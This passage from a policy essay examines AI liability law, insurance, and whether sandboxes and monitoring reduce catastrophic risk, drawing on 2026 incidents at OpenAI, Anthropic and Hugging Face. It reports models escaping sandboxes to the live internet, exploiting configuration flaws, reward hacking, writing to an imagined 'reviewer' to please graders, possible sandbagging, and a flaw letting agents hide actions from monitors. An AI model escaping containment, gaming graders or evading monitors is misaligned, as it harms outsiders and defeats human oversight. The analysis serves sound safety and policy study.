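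The bill would make some accidents easier to prosecute. A developer that tests its model's hacking skills knows the model may have them, so the dispute in court would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of large AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". The threat of prison also partly solves Shavell's problem, because it can deter an executive whose company couldn't pay the damages.

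But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked through a blog it was allowed to use, or the customer whose order history the retailer's agent sent to a stranger. It would raise *s* for harm caused by failed or missing barriers, but not for most harm caused by permitted actions.

A second proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Trahan released it as a draft on 7 October (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

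By early December, there was no sign that either proposal had advanced. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and a group of business leaders has asked them for AI liability rules, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what Congress will do about AI. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in January. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and most Republicans at the September hearing worried more about falling behind China. For now, neither proposal requires any firm to pay, although a cautious company might already plan for one of them to pass.

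### Strict liability and its costs

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Ohm urged Congress to adopt this rule for AI developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers on grounds of negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim for such harm, according to RiverBender's *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

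In the software company's case, a negligence rule could produce the same spending as strict liability if courts knew the right amount. If judges decided that reasonable care meant spending $9 million, the company would spend it. Its total cost would be $9.4 million, including its own expected losses, whereas if it spent less, it would have to pay for outsiders' losses too. But judges may get the amount wrong. If they considered $3 million enough, the company would spend only that, and outsiders would have expected losses of $24 million a year that nobody had to repay.

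A careful company owes nothing under negligence for the incidents that still occur, but under strict liability it pays for those too, which brings its total cost to $19 million. If the agent earned the company $15 million a year, the company would keep it running under negligence and switch it off under strict liability. Switching it off would be better unless other people also gained at least $4 million from the agent, because its total cost to everyone is $19 million.

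Kahn worries that strict liability for AI companies might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Shavell's work helps explain the first concern, since making firms pay for all the harm they cause does little if they can't pay or nobody can identify them.

Unlimited liability is also a serious concern for open-source AI. Someone who publishes a model for free can't monitor the agents that others build with it and earns nothing to cover the risk. Many would stop publishing as a result. That could remove a source of danger to outsiders, but also a means of defence, since Hugging Face relied on a freely downloadable model to investigate July's attack.

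If a developer had to pay for mistakes by the retailer's agent, it might prefer to run the whole customer service operation itself so that it could choose the agent's permissions. Customers might be safer, but the retailer would have less choice and might pay more. A rule could reduce the developer's incentive to take over by making the deployer liable for the permissions it grants and the developer liable for faults in the model, though courts would often struggle to separate the two.

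MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as predicting that liability would affect training as well as containment, with companies made to "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models". This is plausible because a company that pays for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. If training a model to stop when it recognises a real target costs less than a stronger sandbox, some of the extra spending from a higher *s* will go to alignment. The spending model used here counts all of it as containment, so it can't show how a firm would divide the money between the two.

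### Contracts that move the loss

A developer's contract with the retailer may make the retailer "solely responsible" for what the agent does. The haulier never signed that contract, so it can't take away any claim he has against the developer. But the contract can require the retailer to repay the developer if the haulier wins. The developer then loses little, even though it knows more about the model's faults than the retailer does and has far more money.

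A contract that moves a $50 million risk from a developer worth billions to a retailer worth $5 million removes most of the incentive to prevent harm, because the retailer knows little about how the agent fails and bankruptcy limits what it can lose. If the retailer understood the risk and could pay in full, the transfer might matter little. It would demand safer agents or a lower price, and the developer would bear the loss through its sales.

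Blackburn's draft would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability. It would also make the developer and deployer jointly liable if both contributed to the harm, so the haulier could collect the full amount from whichever had the money.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could help with both problems. An insured retailer can pay victims more than it owns, and an insurer can charge less to firms that contain their agents well. But Shavell, in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful firms are, and weakens it when they can't. A firm has little reason to pay for a better sandbox if doing so won't lower its premium.

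Insurers may not yet know what to look for, partly because the AI industry doesn't know either. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that the industry is "still discovering" how autonomous models work and which security controls would contain them. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that ordinary cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that conclusion because her company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk. But if she is even roughly right, a discount for ordinary controls would reward the wrong spending.

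Many insurers are instead dropping AI harm from their policies. A business would normally use general liability insurance to pay a stranger it has injured. Since January 2026, the standard American form has allowed insurers to exclude harm from generative AI, and most large insurers have adopted that wording or something broader, according to Artzt and deVadoss in *Agentic AI and the law*. Kenneally says many companies have lost cover without knowing it.

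Cyber insurance has moved in the other direction, and leading insurers now state that their cyber policies cover security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But the limit for AI may be far below the policy's main limit, such as $500,000 under a $5 million policy. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. As Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* points out, an agent can cause a loss using access the firm deliberately gave it, and the policy may not cover that loss.

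The victim of an attack may be better insured than the firm whose agent carried it out. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, says a typical cyber policy may pay a business that is attacked, whoever or whatever the attacker is, including an autonomous agent. The policy of the firm that ran the agent won't automatically cover the victim's claim. If the victim's insurer pays and can't recover the money from that firm, the loss moves from one outsider to another, and the firm's incentive to spend on containment doesn't change.

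Insurance exclusions have mixed effects on containment. A large company without insurance must pay claims itself, which may make it more careful than if an insurer paid. A small one may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. The retailer is at greater risk of bankruptcy than OpenAI.

Private insurance may not be able to cover the largest losses. Insurance works because most customers don't make claims at the same time, but a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of firms at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

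Artzt and deVadoss compare this with nuclear power in the 1950s, when no insurer would offer unlimited cover for an accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry would have to pay. A similar law for AI could guarantee victims some compensation. But if it capped a developer's losses, it would affect spending in the same way as the software company's $100 million limit, unless it also required a certain standard of containment.

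### Reputation

A firm may also protect outsiders because it fears losing business. Suppose a damaging update would also drive away customers worth $30 million to the software company. Its own loss would rise from $20 million to $50 million, and it would spend about $2.2 million on containment instead of $1 million, even if it paid outsiders nothing.

But customers usually can't see how much a firm spends on security. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, firms try to attract clients by signalling good security but still spend too little on it. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of spending or by moving losses from clients to firms.

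Those clients can at least stop doing business with the firm, but the operator of the price site can't, because it isn't the retailer's customer. The retailer's reputation suffers only if its customers hear about the flood of queries and care enough to shop elsewhere, which seems unlikely.

Publicity matters more to a large AI company, whose customers, staff and regulators follow the news. OpenAI slowed its development and held back a model after the incidents, before any court had ruled against it. But it also faced lawsuits and damage to its own systems, and the incidents may have alarmed its managers, so these decisions don't show how much reputation contributed. Concern for its reputation can also lead a company to stay quiet about an attack, because it may lose many customers if it admits the attack and will lose none if nobody traces the attack to it.

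For the largest developers, *s* is probably above zero because of reputation, the threat of lawsuits and political pressure. It may be close to zero for a small deployer whose victims can't identify it. Premise (3) therefore fits the retailer better than OpenAI, and it fits separate protection for outsiders better than shared barriers.

### Whether developers' own stake would make them careful

A catastrophe would harm the firm as well as outsiders. If an AI system caused mass deaths or people permanently lost control of it, the developer's owners and staff could die too, and its shares would be worthless. On this view, developers have reason to fear catastrophe even without liability law, and several of their executives have warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

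A developer's own loss should not be set at zero, because a catastrophe could destroy the developer too. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a training run with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion and destroy the company. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, so it would pay up to $5 billion for containment that halved the chance. That is far more than the software company would spend.

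But halving the chance is worth $500 billion to the world. The company bears only 1% of the loss, so it values the protection at $5 billion. Its owners also keep the profit if the run goes well. If they expect to gain $100 billion, the run looks very attractive to them even without containment, although the world's expected loss is $1 trillion. Other people might gain from the new model too, but those benefits would have to be worth about $900 billion for the world to break even.

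A purely financial calculation leaves out the risk to the executives' own lives. An executive who put unlimited value on survival would refuse any such run, but people often accept small risks of death for wealth, fame or work they consider important. An executive who accepts a 1% risk for those reasons also imposes it on billions of people who will never share the rewards.

Executives also disagree about the danger. One who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% is more likely to go ahead than one who puts it at 5%, so the companies that continue will tend to be those whose executives worry least. An executive who expects a rival to train a similar model anyway may also believe that she would lose the profit by stopping and barely reduce the danger to her own family.

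There is some evidence that expecting serious harm doesn't by itself make companies stop. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned for the political and public backlash if AI causes a catastrophic incident. The report, which didn't cite specific sources, also said that top AI executives and researchers believe a major incident is inevitable. The incident these executives expect is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. They would probably survive that, and would have much stronger reasons to avoid a disaster that killed them.

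Liability adds little in the worst case, because a company destroyed by a catastrophe can't pay damages. A required containment standard would apply before the training run began, while the company still had money to spend and something to lose by disobeying.

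## Which catastrophic risks containment can reach

A rule that makes a developer build barriers before a training run is useful only if barriers can help prevent or limit a catastrophe. A closed network is one of the main defences against some of the catastrophes people worry about, though it does nothing about others. The claim in premise (4) is therefore too broad. It holds that barriers can't help because catastrophic risks come from training and using frontier models, which containment does not affect.

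### Five routes to catastrophe

A model could act against its developer's intent during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets out three tiers of capability, which OpenAI calls exploratory. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. In the worst case, a model might copy itself to outside servers and earn the money to keep them running. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that some developers test for this ability.

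Anthropic has some evidence of how such behaviour could start. Models sometimes learn to cheat in training, earning the reward without doing the task (reward hacking). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. Anthropic then gave it simulated tasks in which a second model made up the result of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems, and it was willing to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the public models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. The experiment used a higher concentration of bad environments than ordinary training does, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training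 would produce such a model.

The retailer's sandbox doesn't help here, because the retailer gets the model only after the developer has trained and tested it. The developer's barriers matter a great deal, because a model that can't get off a test machine can't copy itself elsewhere or attack a power company. But barriers don't change the model's aims. Anthropic says that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place".

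Thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer's safeguards. METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies in December 2025 and found that 11 covered the security of weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

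The retailer rents access to its model, so it has no weights to guard. The developer does, and the barrier that keeps its agent off the internet also makes it harder to send stolen weights out. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. OpenAI added encryption and other protection for weights when it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical hacking skills. None of these measures can recover a copy that a thief has already made.

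Users could also misuse a model that works as its developer intended. OpenAI's framework describes a model that could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat and, one tier higher, a model that could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. The retailer's permissions might stop an employee from trying this with the shop's agent, but a person who wants a weapon would set up his own agent and choose its permissions. The dangerous output may also be written advice that he then uses in a laboratory.

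Before release, a developer can prevent public misuse by keeping the model to itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. After release, the developer depends on other measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes training methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, classifiers that block harmful requests, and monitoring of users. If a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the classifiers or monitoring. Only the limits trained into the model remain, and a skilled user may be able to train some of those away.

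Competition could push companies to build stronger models faster than anyone can make them safe, especially if AI systems take over the research. METR lists automated AI research, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, among the threats that company policies most often cover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the company to compete at the frontier and set an example of responsible practice there. He says rivals copy such practices once recruits start citing them as a reason to join Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that this happens but thinks the race also drives others toward superintelligence, and that Anthropic's example is "still woefully inadequate".

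The retailer can't affect that race with a sandbox. A developer can use permissions to limit what its research agents may change. If it refuses to train until its barriers are ready, it slows itself down, but its competitors can carry on. Anthropic says one company can pace itself by putting safety ahead of speed, but pacing the whole field needs verifiable coordination between governments and industry.

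Finally, people might gradually hand over so many decisions to agents that they could no longer take them back. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that this could happen even if developers solved alignment, since firms would give AI systems increasing authority "because that is the locally effective thing to do". He argues from incentives and offers no measurements, so this is the most speculative of the five routes. The retailer might let its agent choose the stock this year, set prices next year and decide whom to hire the year after. Permission limits help somewhat, because a person still makes every decision the agent isn't allowed to make. But the retailer can lift a limit whenever a rival gains an advantage by lifting its own. Reliable containment may even speed up the handover by making each extra permission look safe.

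| Route | Retailer's containment | Developer's containment | What neither can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acts against its developer's intent before release | Nothing: the retailer gets the model afterwards | A lot, while the barriers hold: the model can't harm what it can't reach | Change what the model tries to do |
| Theft of weights | Nothing: the retailer holds no weights | A lot: closed networks and restricted access make copying harder | Recall a stolen copy |
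| Misuse by users | Very little: a malicious user sets his own permissions | Some before release, by keeping the public out; none over published weights | Stop a person from acting on a dangerous answer |
| Competition and automated AI research | Nothing: the retailer trains no models | A little: waiting for better barriers slows one company | Slow its rivals |
| Gradual dependence on agents | A little: each limit leaves a decision with a person | Almost nothing: the agents do what customers ask | Keep firms from lifting limits to compete |

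Premise (4) is therefore largely true of the retailer's containment, which few people ever expected to prevent a catastrophe. It is false of the developer's containment when a model misbehaves before release or someone steals its weights, and partly false when someone misuses the model. So the five-step argument does depend on "containment" meaning the retailer's sandbox in premise (1) and the developer's barriers in premise (4).

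### How OpenAI changed its training in August

Soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it decided that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking under OpenAI's safety rules.

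OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, lists the steps the company then took. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. It has begun to separate risky work from the internet so that no single break-in should be enough to get out, and it has removed shared services that agents might exploit. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained at a smaller scale and looked for evidence that its models behaved as intended. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first, and much of the work on Astra had yet to move.

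Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made them more urgent.

OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces. If something looks wrong, they pass the case to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, before the break-in, on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue.

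Monitoring becomes part of containment only when someone can act on an alert and cut the agent off, because watching an agent doesn't by itself limit what it can reach.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. A training project that spent $10 million running its models would need roughly $2 million more to monitor them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill its customers for this. The delays also cost money, but OpenAI says only that the cost is "great" and gives no figure.

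### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic had let others test unreleased models in environments that it now thinks relied too much on a single layer of defence. After its own incidents, it paused outside hacking tests of those models and briefly paused its internal hacking tests. It built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or leave a test environment, block them before they take effect, end the task and alert a person. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review.

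Anthropic searched the records of recent internal tests run in its sandbox tooling and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had made use of configuration flaws in several sandboxes, but they had not compromised any outside system.

A larger effort had begun in April, before any of the incidents became public. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. That month it also froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about four weeks and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. The work on environments was aimed at alignment, because Anthropic believes faulty environments teach models to misbehave.

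Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had focused on training and on agents working inside the company, but the incidents happened outside those two areas.

### The September pause and what followed

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. No harm to outsiders has been reported.

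The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. It adds that a review of its agents' past activity had by then led the company to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. The accidents that became news were evidently a small part of the total.

OpenAI has since settled on a stricter rule. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it says the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access. It also says the Hugging Face incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". The post describes a new control that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, without the cooperation of the individual research project.

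On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: the research organisations METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and the company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

### Safety cases

OpenAI wants any decision that the barriers are good enough to end a pause to be justified in writing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the 11-day pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

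*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Its four parts are scope, objective, arguments and evidence. For a training run, the scope might be one model in one cluster with no internet connection, until the model's abilities grow by a stated amount. The objective sets how much risk is acceptable. The arguments explain why the run meets the objective, perhaps because the model is too weak to do serious harm or because the barriers will hold. The evidence might include the results of attempts to break out. Under this approach, everyone treats the system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case.

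Buhl and colleagues give the example objective of keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. No developer could show this by testing alone, so the developer also has to explain why the barriers work. Even if each test stood for a year of operation, it would take about 30 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low.

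Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. They criticise AI researchers for borrowing the name while arguing mainly about whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. OpenAI's proposal answers part of this criticism by requiring a safety case during training.

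Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision that managers have already made. This is a real danger when an expensive training run is on hold. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though Buhl and colleagues note that most practitioners think they do. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it said it had introduced them into its own process, but we can't judge their quality from that.

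### Barriers against more capable models

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its new barriers. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit.

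One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression program that many websites depend on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them about it. OpenAI's work to strengthen its own barriers therefore also made other people's computers safer.

These tests show that a barrier can look sound until a good enough attacker tries it. OpenAI can test its sandboxes only with the models it has, but the sandboxes are meant to contain the next model, which may be better at finding flaws. A developer can reduce this gap by retesting the barriers as the new model improves. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model try to escape before they begin any hacking test. The escape attempt should be closely supervised, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. But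 the result depends on how hard the model tries. OpenAI's framework includes subtle underperformance when instructed among the abilities of its lowest tier. A model that underperformed without instruction would make a weak barrier look strong.

OpenAI answers that models will soon do most of the security work, including defending against other models, so defence should improve as fast as attack. This is plausible for finding and fixing software flaws, where people can check the repair. It is less reassuring for monitoring, because a developer that relies on one model to report another's misconduct needs the monitoring model to be honest, so containment partly depends on alignment. Anthropic also expects monitoring to get harder as models advance.

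### Whether a short delay is enough

A defender of containment can accept that no barrier will hold forever, because a barrier only has to hold until the developer notices a problem and stops the model. On this view, a sandbox that delays an escape by an hour is valuable if staff can do both in twenty minutes.

The events of 2026 give this reply some support. In July, OpenAI's agents took days to do their damage. When OpenAI later replayed the incident, its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, long before the breach. In September the system worked on a live case, and a person was looking at the alert within 18 minutes of the escape.

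How much safety this provides depends on how often models escape and how often those escapes go unnoticed. Suppose a model escapes in one training run out of 100,000, and a developer makes 200,000 runs a year. The developer can expect two escapes, and the chance of at least one is 86%. If monitors and staff stop 99% of escapes before they cause harm, the chance of a harmful escape falls to about 2%. Now suppose the next model escapes ten times as often, and each escape is ten times as likely to go unnoticed. The developer can expect 20 escapes, two of them harmful, and the chance of at least one harmful escape is 86%. These figures are invented, but they show why the reply is weakest for the most capable models, since the skills that help a model escape may also help it hide.

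Some harm also happens too quickly for a pause to prevent it. Under the August rules, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, and the 35-second control starts only when somebody gives the order. An hour is short compared with the time the agents needed at Hugging Face, but an agent can send out a password or dangerous instructions in seconds, and nobody can then take them back.

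After stopping a model, the developer also has to correct whatever went wrong. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, along with other signs that the model was learning to please a grader. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved version that had not yet learned the habit, and changed the environments. Rollback is well suited to this kind of problem because a habit that exists only in a model's weights disappears when the developer restores earlier weights. Restoring a backup can't undo effects outside the system, such as an email that has already been sent.

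The method works only for problems that somebody sees in time. Anthropic did not notice a tendency to cheat in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. It also says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. If a developer stops a model, finds no cause and restarts it, the barrier has given the developer only a few extra days.

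Still, those days can be valuable to alignment research. Researchers need to watch models misbehave to learn why they do it, and they can do that safely only if the misbehaviour can't affect anyone. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 flawed environments relied on simulated tools for this reason. Premise (4) separates containment from the work that prevents catastrophe, but some of that work, when done in a laboratory, requires containment.

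### Models that have to leave the sandbox

OpenAI describes three stages in putting a model to use. Researchers first train and test it in a sandbox, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. At the second stage, employees may connect the model to the internet and to OpenAI's internal messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that containment does less from then on and that the company must rely more on alignment, monitoring and limits built into the surrounding system.

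A sandbox can hold back a hostile model during training, but if the model behaves well until its developer trusts it, the developer will release it. Every catastrophe that needs a model to act in the world then becomes easier. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training, so the barriers are tightest during development. A model whose faults survive that training would meet weaker barriers afterwards.

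Even testers sometimes need to give a model internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no sandbox had failed. Anthropic now wants such tests to run without internet access by default, with exceptions only where testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

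### Who decides that a barrier is good enough

The developer that wants to train the next model also decides whether its barriers are adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the industry's testing still takes place inside the companies.

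Self-assessment can fail even when it is done in good faith. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

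The November agreements give outsiders more access to OpenAI, within limits. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use and whether its monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors publish what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue training.

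### Rules for models before release

Most company policies initially focused on the danger of releasing a model. METR found that 9 of the 12 policies it compared in December 2025 set conditions for halting deployment and 8 set conditions for halting development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic softened its commitment to pause, so the second number probably overstates what companies are now bound to do.

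OpenAI's rules depend on how dangerous the model is. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have appropriate security controls while it develops the model and sufficient safeguards before it deploys it. The requirement to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development applies only at the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. That requirement led to part of the August pause. The policy therefore affected training, but OpenAI had written the rule, judged that Astra might reach the "Critical" level, and decided how long to stop.

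The law mostly requires companies to follow plans they write themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both. The framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm, a far lower threshold than the tens of thousands of deaths that Buhl and colleagues give as an example of catastrophe.

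But the framework's procedures apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. A model that escaped during training might not have been deployed at all. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework covers internal practices that go beyond the law, so outsiders depend on a voluntary policy for much of what happens before release.

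Governments have noticed the gap but haven't closed it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, says that risks now emerge during development itself and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help companies agree on better practices, but says it isn't seeking to make them compulsory. Wiblin thinks both parties in the US Congress might support a law requiring companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models. If President Trump vetoed it, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him.

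## Whether money spent on containment lowers catastrophic risk

Even if all four premises of the five-step argument are true, its conclusion, (5), doesn't follow. A law requiring companies to secure their weights would make them spend more on containment, and if (5) were true, that money would do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

Premises (1) to (3), which concern whom containment protects and why firms buy it, don't settle whether protection bought for selfish reasons also helps everyone else. In April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company was guarding its own property, but the effort also lowered a catastrophic risk, because a stolen copy of a dangerous model would threaten everyone.

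Premise (4), that containment doesn't address catastrophic risks at all, seems to rule this out. The premise is false of a developer's barriers, but even if it were true, spending on containment could change the risk indirectly. A developer might fund a sandbox by cutting its alignment team, which would raise the risk. Or it might learn something from building the sandbox that helps alignment researchers elsewhere, which would lower it. The argument for (5) therefore also needs the premise that such indirect effects don't lower the risk on balance.

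Containment might block some routes to catastrophe and still leave the world no safer, if it took money away from better work or encouraged people to take more risks.

### Four effects of an extra dollar

An extra dollar of containment can strengthen barriers against the catastrophes that barriers can prevent. It can also draw money, staff or computing power away from other safety work, make people willing to use more capable agents or supervise them less, and produce tools and findings that others can use. Adding these up gives a rough formula:

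change in catastrophic risk = −(*c* × *r*) + *d* + *w* − *k*

Here *c* is the share of the risk that containment covers, and *r* is the proportion by which the new spending cuts that share. *d* is the risk reduction the displaced work would have achieved, *w* is the risk that wider use adds, and *k* is the risk reduction from shared tools and knowledge.

Suppose containment addresses 30% of catastrophic risk and the spending cuts that part by a fifth, lowering total risk by 6%. The money came from alignment work that would have lowered total risk by 4%, and the new barriers encourage wider use, which adds 3%. Nobody else learns anything from the spending, so *k* is zero. Total risk rises by 1% (−6 + 4 + 3), even though the barriers work as intended.

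| Input | Value in the example | The spending lowers risk if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk covered (*c*) | 30% | above 35% |
| Cut in that share (*r*) | 20% | above 23.3% |
| Reduction lost with displaced work (*d*) | 4% | below 3% |
| Risk added by wider use (*w*) | 3% | below 2% |
| Reduction from shared knowledge (*k*) | 0% | above 1% |

All these inputs are invented, so the 1% rise isn't an estimate, but the example shows that a modest change in any one of them can turn a rise in risk into a fall. *d* is the input most worth investigating, because it depends on where the money comes from, which outsiders can sometimes find out. If the developer funds its barriers by delaying a new product, *d* is zero and the risk falls by 3%. If it instead delays training a more dangerous model, *d* could be negative, in which case the risk would fall by more than 3%.

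For the retailer, *c* is close to zero. It would otherwise have spent the money on advertising or a delivery van, so *d* is zero as well. Its sandbox might lead it to hand more decisions to the agent, or another firm might copy a good design, but either effect would be tiny for one shop. The conclusion in (5) is roughly right for the retailer. It could be wrong for many thousands of retailers together, if good sandboxes led them all to hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept.

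### Containment as a licence for wider use

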